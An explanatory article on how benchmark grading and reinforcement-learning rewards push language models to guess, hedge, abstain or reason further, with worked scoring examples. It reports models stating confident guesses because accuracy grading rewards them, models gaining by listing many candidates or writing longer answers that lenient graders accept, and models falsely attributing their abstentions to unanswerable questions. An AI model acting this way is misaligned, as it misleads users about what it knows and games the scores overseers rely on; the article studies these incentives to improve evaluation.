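# Guessing, hedging and abstaining: how grading rules shape the answers of language models

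## How language models are graded and what they can do when unsure

A large language model is a computer program that answers questions and carries out other tasks by producing text, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. It often cannot answer a question with certainty, and can then guess, hedge, abstain or work further on the problem. Which option scores best depends on the grading rule, which sets the points that a test or training procedure gives for a correct answer, a wrong answer and an abstention. Developers use these points both to compare finished models and to train new ones, so the grading rule influences how a model responds when it is unsure.

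*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) includes a question about which Dutch footballer scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. The answer is Wout Weghorst. An unsure model can guess, and state flatly that it was Virgil van Dijk. It can hedge, which means giving an answer without fully committing to it, such as "probably Weghorst, but I would have to check" or a list of two or three names. It can abstain by saying "I don't know". It can also reason through what it remembers of the match, or search for a report of it, and then answer "Weghorst".

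Most tests of language models use accuracy grading, which gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Hedging doesn't change the score. If the correct answer is Weghorst, "Weghorst" and "probably Weghorst" both earn 1, while "van Dijk" and "probably van Dijk" both earn 0. A vague answer earns 0 even if it is true. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) contrasts "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn" as answers to a question about a date, and only the first could earn the point. Abstaining always earns 0. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a stranger's birthday, where a random date has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. Guessing instead of abstaining never lowers the score, and over thousands of questions the small gains add up.

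Doing more work can also raise a model's score under accuracy grading, provided it leads to the right answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a model that answers directly, how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", and told it to reply only if it knew. In ten trials it answered "2" or "3". DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and arrived at 1. Abstaining would have been more honest than guessing for DeepSeek-V3, but the question could be answered with more work.

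### Benchmarks and graders

The World Cup question comes from SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short questions, each with a single answer that two people agreed on independently. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with reference answers and a scoring procedure, which lets developers compare models on the same task. Wei and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI's own models was wrong, so SimpleQA has many questions that models of that time had reason to be unsure about. They estimate that about 3% of the questions or reference answers are faulty. They leave open whether a model that does well on short factual questions also does well in long answers that contain many facts.

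A grader marks the responses. For multiple-choice questions, it can be a few lines of code that check whether the response exactly matches the right option. For programming tasks, it runs the model's code against a set of tests. Free-form answers are harder to grade, because "Weghorst", "Wout Weghorst" and "Weghorst, twice" can all be correct, and the grader is usually another language model. In SimpleQA, that model is given the question, the reference answer and the response, and returns one of three marks: correct, incorrect or not attempted. Wei and colleagues read 300 marked responses by hand and disagreed with the grader on two.

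Such graders have the most room to differ on hedged answers. The original SimpleQA instructions mark a hedged right answer as correct and a hedged wrong answer as incorrect. They also mark a response as incorrect if it offers several candidates without settling on one. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a cleaned-up set of 1,000 of the questions, changed that last rule. Haas, Yona and colleagues had the original grader mark the same responses ten times, and the responses whose marks varied most included soft refusals and claims that the information does not exist. Under the revised instructions, a list of candidates counts as not attempted unless the response finally commits to one.

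Changing a mark from "incorrect" to "not attempted" makes no difference under accuracy grading, since both are worth 0. Under a rule that takes points off for errors, the change avoids the whole penalty, so a model could lose fewer points by listing several names instead of choosing one. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a later benchmark that builds on the SimpleQA marks, reports the share of unattempted questions as the "hedging rate", which also includes plain "I don't know" answers. Hedging and abstaining are worth distinguishing because a hedge still gives the reader an answer.

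### From marks to rewards

The same marks can train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model produces responses, a scoring procedure assigns each one a reward, and the training algorithm makes highly rewarded responses more likely. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for the version in which a program checks the answer. A verifiably correct response earns a fixed reward and any other response earns 0. This is accuracy grading applied during training, where it changes the model itself and not only its ranking.

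A widely used algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the algorithm compares the reward of each with the average of the group. Answers above the average become more likely and answers below it less likely. The size of the push, known as the advantage, is

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation,

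as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sets out for rewards of 1 and 0.

The formula pushes a model towards guessing. Suppose a model tries the World Cup question eight times, abstains seven times and once happens to guess "Weghorst". The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the lucky guess gets an advantage of about +2.6 and each abstention about −0.4. These numbers would be the same if the model had known the answer on that one attempt, or if it had given seven wrong names instead of abstaining. If all eight attempts earn 0, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the reward on that question.

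To change the incentive to guess, a reward must score abstentions and errors differently. Lowering both from 0 to −1 does not help. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models with GRPO on a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for everything else. These values produce the same advantages as 1 and 0 because GRPO subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation.

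### What the scores measure

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) uses "hallucination" to mean a plausible falsehood stated confidently. In its opening example, three popular chatbots expanded the acronym PGGB in three different ways, all wrong. On a test of short questions, researchers usually treat the share of wrong answers as the hallucination rate, though this also includes wrong answers that the model hedged.

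Coverage is the share of questions a model answers instead of abstaining. Attempted accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct. The table applies both measures to an invented case in which a model can answer 40 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. On the other 60, a quick guess would be right one time in four.

| What the model does | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Coverage | Attempted accuracy |
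|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses on all 60 | 55 | 45 | 0 | 100% | 55% |
| Abstains on all 60 | 40 | 0 | 60 | 40% | 100% |
| Works on the 60, then answers 40 of them | 72 | 8 | 20 | 80% | 90% |
| Answers only the 5 easiest questions | 5 | 0 | 95 | 5% | 100% |

Accuracy, here the number in the "Correct" column, ranks the guesser above the model that abstains on all 60, although the guesser gave 45 wrong answers to gain 15 correct ones. Attempted accuracy reverses the order, but it also gives a perfect score to the model that answered five questions and skipped 35 others it could have answered correctly. *The FACTS Leaderboard* describes the same conflict, noting that guessing is the best strategy for accuracy while attempted accuracy encourages models to abstain.

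Real scores can differ as much. When Haas and colleagues tested models from 2025 without search tools, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 had almost the same attempted accuracy, 53.8% and 54.1%. But GPT-5 attempted 94.6% of the questions and Claude Opus 4 only 35.5%, so their accuracies on all questions were 50.9% and 19.2%. With tools, scores on this benchmark were nearly perfect, so for many such questions the best response to doubt is to look the answer up.

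Zhang and colleagues explain why no single score can show which model abstains better. Any score over all the questions has to place an abstention somewhere on the scale from a wrong answer to a right one. Accuracy counts it as wrong, accuracy minus the hallucination rate puts it halfway, and the hallucination rate counts it as right, so a model can improve its hallucination rate by withholding answers at random. They propose comparing how often models are wrong at the same coverage, meaning when they answer the same share of questions. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this idea to Chow's 1970 work on classifiers that may reject a case in exchange for a penalty, and to later research on the trade-off between coverage and error.

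To abstain on the right questions, a model needs some indication of which of its answers are likely to be wrong. Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. When a calibrated model gives a set of answers 75% confidence, three quarters of them are correct. In the invented case above, it would give its quick guesses 25%. A model that knows very little can still be perfectly calibrated. Wei and colleagues asked models for a best guess together with a percentage. Answers with higher stated confidence were more often correct, but the percentages were consistently too high. The researchers also asked each question 100 times and found that the answers a model repeated most often were more likely to be right. Both stated confidence and repetition therefore gave some information about which answers were reliable.

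*Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), sorts the reasons for abstaining by whether they concern the query, the model's knowledge or human values. A question may be ambiguous or ask for something nobody could know. The model may lack the fact or be unsure of it. Or the request may be harmful, as when someone wants help making a weapon. A model that declines a harmful request may know the answer but withhold it to keep it from the user. A test should treat abstaining from ignorance differently and judge it by the model's chance of being right.

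### Penalties in exams for people

Examiners dealt with guessing long before language models existed. The SAT, an American college-entrance exam, used to take off a quarter of a point for each wrong multiple-choice answer. With five options, a blind guess wins 1 point one time in five and loses a quarter of a point the other four times, which averages zero. A student who could rule out one option gained by guessing, since the expected score rose to a sixteenth of a point. Answering therefore beat leaving a blank when the chance of being right was above one in five, the correctness threshold set by the penalty. Inside Higher Ed reported that students played "strategy games" over how many options they had to eliminate before guessing. PBS's *College Board redesigns the SAT* reported that the College Board, which runs the exam, had announced it would drop the penalty in a redesign taking effect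 in 2016. Adams (2014), in *College Board Unveils 'Draft' Materials for New SAT*, gives the date as spring of that year. Since the change, leaving a multiple-choice question blank has had no advantage over guessing. Other exams kept their penalties, and Kalai and colleagues, in their 2025 paper, list India's JEE, NEET and GATE among the national exams that use or have used them. They stress that these exams state the rule in the instructions, so candidates can work out when a guess is worth making. A language model taking a benchmark usually isn't given the scoring rule.

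### Two ways to fail

A grading rule can push a model into either of two failures. One is guessing without grounds, where the model gives a specific answer because it might score, and the user can't tell the guess from knowledge. Grading by accuracy encourages this, and the standard remedy is to penalize errors.

The other is declining or hedging without trying. A model that says "I don't know" to the letter-counting question avoids an error, but spelling out the word would have given it the answer. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports an experiment that tests something close to this. The researchers took questions on which models chose "Unknown" when the prompt offered it, then removed that option and asked again. The models were right about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. Abstaining would still have been the better choice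 if wrong answers were penalized heavily enough. But when asked why they had abstained, the models attributed at least 94.6% of the cases to the question being unanswerable. A user who believed that explanation would have stopped looking for an answer that the model could often have given.

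## Theory: the best answer under each grading rule when knowledge is fixed

A grading rule affects a model's answers only when the model is unsure, so the theory starts with why a model trained on a very large body of text is still unsure of so much. Kalai and colleagues trace part of the cause to pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word of that text. They proved that a well-trained base model, which has been through pretraining only, will produce some errors even if everything in its training text is true.

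### Errors from error-free text

The proof compares producing statements with judging them. Take a set of plausible statements, some valid and the rest errors. Build a test in which half the items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half are errors picked at random. The task is to label each item as valid or not. Any base model can do this, because it assigns every statement a probability. It labels a statement valid if that probability is above a cutoff, 1 divided by the number of possible errors. The theorem is

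err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here err is the chance that the model produces an error, and err_iiv is the share of test items it mislabels ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). |V| is the number of valid statements, and |E| is the number of errors. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration at the cutoff as the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cutoff and their total probability in the training text.

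The factor of 2 arises because an error that the model labels valid has a probability above 1/|E| in the model but makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. Valid statements that the model labels invalid all lie below the cutoff. A calibrated model gives the region below the cutoff the same total probability as the training text does. The valid statements there have a combined probability of at most |V|/|E| in the model, since each has a probability of 1/|E| or less, so the rest of the region's probability must fall on errors.

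Birthdays illustrate the bound. Suppose a person's birthday never appears in the training text, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just under the cutoff of 1/364, so the model labels all of them invalid. Its only mistake is the true date, which makes up half of the test, so err_iiv is one half. No date is above the cutoff, so δ is zero, and the bound is 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The model's actual error rate, 364/365, is also about 99.7%.

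A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors at all. This is consistent with the theorem because the model is badly miscalibrated. If the training text always states the birthday, δ is 1 and the bound falls below zero. Pretraining tends to prevent such miscalibration. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the size of the slope of the usual training loss when the probabilities of all statements above the cutoff are scaled up or down together. If δ is not zero, some rescaling would lower the loss, and training tends to make that change. Their 2025 preprint reproduces OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the base model is well calibrated and the model after reinforcement learning is less so. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, since a database of questions and answers with a calculator attached would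 never hallucinate if it replied "I don't know" to everything else.

### Facts that appear once

The expected number of errors depends on how many facts are missing from the training text, which nobody can count directly. Alan Turing devised an estimate for such problems. If a birdwatcher has logged 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species logged only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Kalai and colleagues apply the same estimate to facts. They call a question a singleton if its answer appears exactly once in the training data. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples.

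Their result covers arbitrary facts, where each question has one right answer and no answer gives a clue to any other. For a fact missing from the training data, one can imagine that somebody draws the right answer at random after training has ended. No labelling method can then be right more than half the time on average. Doubling that error of one half gives an error rate of about one on missing facts, so the overall error rate is at least roughly the share of missing facts, which the singleton rate estimates. With a probability of at least 99%,

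err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where N is the number of training examples and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The 2 is there because both the right answer and "I don't know" count as valid.

If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The correction terms are small only when there is a lot of data, so the guaranteed minimum for a perfectly calibrated model is 18% with 100 million training examples but less than 8% with one million. The bound is close to the best a calibrated model can do. In the supplement, Kalai and colleagues construct a calibrated model that memorises every fact it has seen. On unseen facts, it abstains as often as the training text does and otherwise picks an answer at random. With 100 million examples, its error rate would be at most 20.1%. Adding "I don't know"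 to the training text therefore doesn't remove the problem, because a calibrated model learns to abstain only as often as the text does and still guesses the rest of the time.

The bound is uninformative about facts that appear many times. Base models rarely get country capitals wrong, but they often invent references to books and articles, even though most publications are mentioned repeatedly. Kalai and colleagues suggest that these invented references may come from a poor model, meaning one that can't represent the pattern well or hasn't fitted it. Their clearest example of a poor model is the trigram model of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the previous two. It could not tell whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", because the "she" or "he" was too far back, so it had to be wrong at least half the time on an even mix of the two. False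 statements in the training text and problems that are too hard to compute also cause errors.

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested the link between singletons and errors. Miao and Kearns trained bigram models, which choose each item by looking only at the one before it, on film records listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. Each model learned from 10,000 records and then generated 10,000 more, and any generated record that matched no real film counted as a hallucination. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. The theorem allows a rate of 50% because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose. Miao and Kearns used the bound as a guide to the direction of the effects and did not check the inequality strictly, because the exact relationship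 varied too much between models and datasets.

Miao and Kearns also raised miscalibration on purpose. With the singleton share held at about 28%, they trained T5-Small, a small language model, on invented biographies and repeated 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training. Hallucinations fell by roughly 40%, because the model shifted probability towards facts it had learned well. Its accuracy when asked for a specific fact stayed about the same, whereas ordinary training would have kept improving it. In two GPT-2 models, repetition at the start of training reduced hallucinations by only 8–10%, and repetition at the end increased them. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports a rerun of the bigram set-up. Repetition reduced hallucinations modestly, but the reduction did not grow steadily with the amount repeated. The evidence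 is therefore stronger for the link between singletons and hallucination than for how much repetition reduces hallucination. The test was also not fully independent of the theory. Miao and Kearns thank Kalai and Vempala for discussions, and their paper's two reviewers have the same initials and employers as Kalai and Vempala.

The bigram models could only produce a film record. A model that answers questions can also abstain. Whether it should abstain when it has not learned a fact depends on the grading rule.

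### Why abstaining never pays under accuracy grading

Under accuracy grading, abstaining always scores 0. Every question has a finite number of plausible answers, at least one of which is correct, so a test-taker's probabilities for the separate answers must add up to at least 1. At least one answer therefore has some chance of being right, so the best guess has an expected score above 0 and is strictly better than abstaining, however small its chance of being right.

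Kalai and colleagues prove this for any beliefs the test-taker may hold, including mistaken ones. The result requires only that abstaining earns nothing and that some answer earns the point. It doesn't apply to a question whose reference answer is "cannot be determined", since that response would be correct.

### The threshold under an error penalty

Suppose instead that a wrong answer loses L points. A test-taker whose best answer has a probability p of being right gains 1 point with probability p and loses L with probability 1 − p. The expected score of answering is

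p − (1 − p)L = (1 + L)p − L.

Abstaining still earns 0, so answering is better when this expression is positive, which is when p is greater than the correctness threshold, L/(1 + L). Kalai and colleagues credit the approach to Chow's 1970 work on classifiers. Chow's rule accepts the most likely class only if its probability exceeds a threshold that depends on how heavily errors are penalized compared with rejections, which is L/(1 + L) for the points used here.

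The table gives the expected score of answering for three levels of p. Abstaining earns 0 in every row.

| Error penalty L | Correctness threshold | p = 0.3 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −1.8 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −6.0 | −3.0 | 0 |

With no penalty, even the answer with a 30% chance is worth giving. With a penalty of 1 it should be withheld, and with a penalty of 3 so should the answer with a 60% chance. At a penalty of 9, answering with 90% confidence and abstaining have the same expected score. The SAT's old quarter-point penalty fits the same formula, since 0.25/1.25 is the one-in-five threshold. (The 2025 preprint pairs a threshold of 0.75 with a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3, as does the later paper.)

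When the penalty for a wrong answer is high, test-takers who misjudge their chance of being right can lose many points. With a penalty of 3, a test-taker who is 90% confident but right only 60% of the time would answer and lose an average of 0.6 points per question. Abstaining when the true chance is 90% would give up the same amount.

### Credit for abstaining

A grader can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for an abstention. The expected score for answering is then p, the chance of being right, so answering is better when p is greater than t. If abstaining earns 0.75, a test-taker should answer only when the chance of being right is above 75%. Kalai and colleagues used this version in their main experiment because it is easier to explain.

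Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t converts the abstention credit into a penalty for wrong answers. A correct answer still earns 1, an abstention now earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −t/(1 − t), which is −L when t = L/(1 + L). With t = 0.75, the penalty is 3. The conversion changes every score in the same way, so it can't change which response has the highest expected score. At a 60% chance of being correct, answering scores 0.15 points less than abstaining under the credit and 0.6 points less under the penalty. The second gap is four times as large because dividing by 0.25 multiplies every difference between scores by four.

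The choice between the rules changes the reported scores. A model that abstains on every question scores 0 under a penalty of 3 and 75% under the equivalent credit. In training with GRPO, the choice makes no difference, because the advantage formula cancels the conversion between the two rules.

### Why the question should state the rule

The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on what someone will do with the answer. Kalai and colleagues compare an invented expansion of an acronym with a false claim about how many people an elevator can carry. For elevator capacity, the direction of the error also matters, because an overestimate is more dangerous than an underestimate. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Any penalty above zero gives that ranking, so it doesn't settle how large the penalty should be. A "net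 score" in a recent Anthropic report sets the penalty at 1, which makes answering worthwhile when the chance of being correct is above 50%, a threshold that may suit trivia better than questions about drug doses.

The size of the penalty can also decide which of two models scores higher. In the previous section's invented case of 100 questions, with a penalty of L per error, the guesser scores 55 − 45L points and the model that abstained when unsure scores 40. The guesser scores higher only if L is below one third. Someone who disagrees about how harmful an error is can therefore fairly dispute the ranking.

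Kalai and colleagues propose an open rubric, a question that includes how the grader will score errors and abstentions. In one wording they suggest, the grader tells the model to answer only if its confidence is above t, then lists the points for a right answer, a mistake and "I don't know". For t = 0, which is accuracy grading, the grader can just ask for a best guess. Graders don't have to agree on how harmful an error would be, because the test measures whether a model responds well to the stated penalty, so even an arbitrary penalty is fair to every model.

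Stating the penalty in the question also allows a single model to do well at every penalty. A model with a 60% chance of answering a question correctly should answer if the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point and abstain if it is 3. If the question doesn't mention the penalty, the model has to respond the same way in both cases. Always abstaining gives up an average of 0.2 points when the penalty is 1, and always answering loses an average of 0.6 points when it is 3. Kalai and colleagues want developers to add such statements to popular benchmarks, including programming tests, because a separate hallucination test has little influence if the main rankings continue to reward guessing. They tried the idea on four models, in an experiment covered under prompting below.

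Open rubrics have an acknowledged drawback. People rarely say how confident an assistant must be before it answers, so a closed rubric is closer to ordinary use. If its penalties were chosen to suit each question, a closed rubric could also test whether a model recognises that an error about an elevator is worse than an error about an acronym, which the stated penalty in an open rubric would already reveal.

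### The arithmetic of hedged answers

Besides giving one answer or abstaining, a model can list several answers. Suppose it gives Wout Weghorst a 40% chance of being the scorer in the World Cup question and Memphis Depay 30%, and spreads the remaining 30% thinly over other players. It could name Weghorst, name both players without choosing between them, or abstain. The expected score of naming both depends on how the grader treats a list.

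| Error penalty L | Names Weghorst only | Names both: any hit earns the point | Names both: a list counts as wrong | Names both: a list counts as abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.2 | 0.4 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 3 | −1.4 | −0.2 | −3.0 | 0 |

If an answer earns the point whenever any name in it is correct, naming both players scores better than naming one, whatever the penalty for being wrong. The second name raises the chance of being right by 0.3 and lowers the chance of being wrong by the same amount. A third name would help again, and the best response would be to list the whole Dutch squad. A grader that accepts vague answers has the same problem, because "sometime in autumn" amounts to a list of about 90 dates.

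If a list counts as wrong, as under the original SimpleQA instructions, naming both players is never better than abstaining. The model should name Weghorst when the penalty is below two thirds of a point and abstain when it is above. If a list counts as abstaining, as in SimpleQA Verified, the same cutoff applies, but above it the model can give both names without losing points. A model that has narrowed the question down to two players then gets the same score as one that has no idea, although the two names would be useful to a reader willing to check them.

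If the grader splits the point between the names on a list, naming both players earns half a point with a probability of 0.7, or 0.35 on average, which is less than the 0.4 for naming Weghorst alone. But if a wrong answer loses more than a sixth of a point, naming both is again the better choice, because it is less likely to incur the penalty.

Qualifying words work differently, since "probably Weghorst" contains only one candidate. If the grader ignores the qualifier, the model has no reason to add it or leave it out. If the grader treats any qualified answer as an abstention, the model does best to say "probably" when its chance of being right is below the threshold and to leave the word out when the chance is above. Readers could then learn from the word only which side of the threshold the model was on. Kalai and colleagues note that their scheme of right, wrong and abstain is deliberately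 simple and that extending it to phrases such as "I would guess" would be desirable.

### Scoring stated confidence

Another option is to ask for the confidence as a number and score that as well. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened. If a model states a confidence of q, it loses (1 − q)² when its answer is right and q² when it is wrong. With a true chance p of being right, the expected loss is

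p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first part depends on q, and it reaches its minimum of zero when q equals p. An honest report therefore gives the lowest expected loss, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. With a true chance of 60%, stating 60% gives an expected loss of 0.24, stating 90% gives 0.33 and stating 100% gives 0.40.

Some reasonable-looking scores lack this property. If the loss is the absolute difference instead of the squared difference, and the true chance is 60%, an honest report has an expected loss of 0.48, while claiming to be certain has an expected loss of only 0.40. A model trained on that score would learn to exaggerate its confidence.

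When the Brier score is used alone, a model can give an absurd answer to every question, state 0% confidence each time and have no loss. This is because the second part of the loss, p(1 − p), is small when an answer is almost certainly wrong as well as when it is almost certainly right. Kalai and colleagues make a similar objection to using calibration error as a measure of hallucination, since a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated. Adding a point for a correct answer solves the problem. An honest model's expected score is then p − p(1 − p) = p², so it does best by choosing its most likely answer and reporting its confidence truthfully.

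This combined score is closely related to the abstention credit. Imagine that a grader marks the same question at every value of t from 0 to 1 and counts the model as answering whenever its stated confidence q is above t. The average of all those marks is

½ × (1 + correct − Brier loss),

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The combined score therefore rewards a model for being useful to people with different thresholds, without the grader having to choose one. A reader who needs to be 90% sure can ignore an answer with a stated confidence of 60%, while another reader makes use of it. Kalai and colleagues point out that some users would disregard the warning, and that for many purposes it may be better to withhold such an answer.

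### Assumptions behind the thresholds

These results all describe a test-taker that maximises its expected score, knows the grading rule and knows its own chance of being right. Language models meet these conditions only in part. A model produces the responses its training has made likely, without necessarily calculating expected scores. Training can still move it towards the best response, as when GRPO makes a lucky guess more likely, but this takes many examples and may not carry over to a test with a different penalty. On a closed rubric, the model has no information about the penalty.

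The model's estimate of p can also be wrong. In the experiment by Kalai and colleagues, all four models were so overconfident at penalties of 3 and 9 that they scored below zero, which is worse than abstaining on every question, even though the questions included the rule. Raising the penalty doesn't correct a bad estimate, but it does take more points off for each error and give the model a reason to abstain on questions it would have got right.

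Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that language models used as graders sometimes accept wrong answers, especially long ones, even in mathematics. If a grader accepts one wrong answer in ten, a response with a chance p of being right earns the point with probability 0.9p + 0.1. With a penalty of 1, the value of p above which answering beats abstaining then falls from 50% to about 44%. If the grader accepts longer or more confident wrong answers more often, the model also gains by writing longer or more confident answers.

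The formulas treat p as fixed. That may be accurate for an obscure birthday, since a model without a search tool can't work out a date it never learned. It is much less accurate for counting the letters in a word or solving an equation, where a model can raise p by computing for longer before it answers.

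## Theory: grading rules when working out the answer takes effort

A model that can reason, search or check its work before answering can partly control its chance of being right. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, point out that confidence then depends on the solver, the amount of computation allowed and the checking procedure as well as on the problem. The model often has to decide whether more searching is worth the extra computation before it has any answer to judge, and the grading rule affects that decision too.

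### When work pays

Suppose a model's best guess is right with probability p0. Work raises the probability to p1 and costs c points, which stand for reasoning tokens, searches or time. After the work the model can still abstain. Working is the better choice if it raises the model's best available score by more than c. Under an error penalty L, that score is p − (1 − p)L or 0, whichever is higher, so

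gain from work = max(0, p1 − (1 − p1)L) − max(0, p0 − (1 − p0)L).

The table uses invented numbers, with p0 = 0.2.

| Error penalty L | Best score without work | Gain if work reaches 0.7 | Gain if work reaches 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

With a penalty of 3, a model whose work would give it a 70% chance of being right should still abstain, because answering would lose 0.2 points on average. It therefore does best to abstain without doing the work, however little effort the work would take. If the work would make the model nearly certain of its answer, both penalties make the work more worthwhile than accuracy grading does.

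A penalty makes work more attractive by removing the 0.2 points that the model could have earned by guessing, but less attractive by taking points off for the errors that remain after the work. The incentive to work is stronger than under accuracy grading as long as L is below p0/(1 − p1), which is two thirds of a point when work raises the chance of a correct answer to 0.7 and 4 points when work raises it to 0.95. Once L reaches p1/(1 − p1), which is about 2.3 in the first case and 19 in the second, work gains nothing. On a question where a guess has almost no chance, such as a calculation with a ten-digit answer, there are no guessing points to remove, so a penalty can only weaken the full incentive to work that accuracy grading already gives.

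The effect of a penalty also depends on whether the model can tell if its work has succeeded. The table assumes that work always leaves the model 70% sure. Suppose instead that work produces a conclusive answer 70% of the time and nothing usable otherwise. The model can then answer when the work succeeds and abstain when it fails, scoring 0.7 on average even with a penalty of 3. Heavy penalties therefore discourage work that ends in a proof or a reliable source much less than work whose result stays doubtful.

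More work doesn't always raise the chance of being right. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) tested eight models on four benchmarks and found that they often succeeded more overall at higher reasoning effort, but sometimes failed tasks they had solved at lower effort. More effort also may not help a model decide when to abstain. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 mini by asking it to fix bugs that didn't exist, so the right response was to leave the code alone. The model did so 61.5% of the time at the lowest reasoning effort and 65.8% at the highest, a difference that was not statistically significant.

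### Where penalties and abstention credits differ

An error penalty of 3 and an abstention credit of 0.75 have the same correctness threshold, so the best response is the same under both when the model's knowledge is fixed, but it can differ when working out the answer takes effort. Suppose work would give the model a 0.95 chance of being correct. Under the credit, the model can score 0.75 by abstaining at once, so the work gains only 0.20 points. Under the penalty, the same work gains 0.8. If the effort is equivalent to losing 0.3 points, the model should do the work under the penalty and abstain immediately under the credit. An abstention credit can never make work more attractive than accuracy grading does, because it only changes the score for abstaining.

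The factor of four between the two gains comes from converting between the rules, and it matters when the penalty for work is a fixed number of points. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) trained some models with a penalty of 0.0001 points for each output token beyond a minimum length. At that rate, 3,000 extra tokens deduct 0.3 points, enough to make the difference in the example.

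Effort can also discount the reward. In *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026), each exploratory step, such as a search, multiplies the final reward by a factor below 1. Multiplying all the scores by four then doesn't affect whether searching is better than abstaining, but the score for abstaining still does. If the factor is 0.75 and one search raises the chance of a correct answer to 0.95, searching and then answering has an expected score of 0.6 under the penalty, which beats the 0 for abstaining. Under the credit, the expected score is 0.71, less than the 0.75 for abstaining at once.

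Under GRPO, the penalty for wrong answers and the credit for abstaining remain equivalent only if the reward includes no deduction for work. GRPO cancels the scale of the total reward but not the ratio of the deduction to the points. A credit of 0.75 with a deduction of 0.3 therefore gives the same advantages as a penalty of 3 with a deduction of 1.2.

Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) prove in *EchoSpec* that normalisation cancels the size of the penalty when a group of attempts contains only abstentions and errors. Suppose a model abstains twice and answers wrongly six times. Each abstention gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each error about −0.6, whether the penalty is 0.1 or 10. On questions that the model can't yet solve, a small penalty therefore pushes it towards abstaining as strongly as a large one, even if more work would have led to the answer. Yang and colleagues avoid this by subtracting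 the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation.

In the economics of scoring rules, *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) defines the incentive to acquire information as the difference between the best expected scores with and without it. An agent does the work only if this difference outweighs the effort. A proper scoring rule can therefore get an honest report from an agent that hasn't done the work, and *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) studies which proper rules give the strongest incentive to do it when payments are bounded. Adding a point for correctness to the Brier score gives an expected score of p², where p is the probability that the answer is correct. If p starts at 0.2, work that raises it to 0.7 gains 0.45 points, and work that raises it to 0.95 gains 0.86. This rule therefore rewards partial progress that a penalty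 of 3 for wrong answers would not.

### Abstaining partway through

So far the model has chosen only once whether to work. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) lets the model abstain at any token of its reasoning and receive a fixed credit t for doing so. The value of continuing is the probability that the final answer will be right, given the question and everything the model has written so far. Under their rule, the model abstains as soon as this value falls below t.

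The value can be much higher than the model's confidence in its current best guess. If work would reliably raise a model's confidence from 20% to 95%, the value is 0.95 before the work begins, so with a threshold of t = 0.75 the model should continue. If it compared its current 20% with the threshold instead, it would give up on a question it could have answered. If the reasoning later goes wrong and the value falls to 0.3, the model should stop.

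Their reward does not penalize tokens, so the rule would let a long derivation continue at a value of 0.76 for an expected gain of only 0.01. To account for effort, one would have to subtract a penalty for the expected remaining work from the value before comparing it with t.

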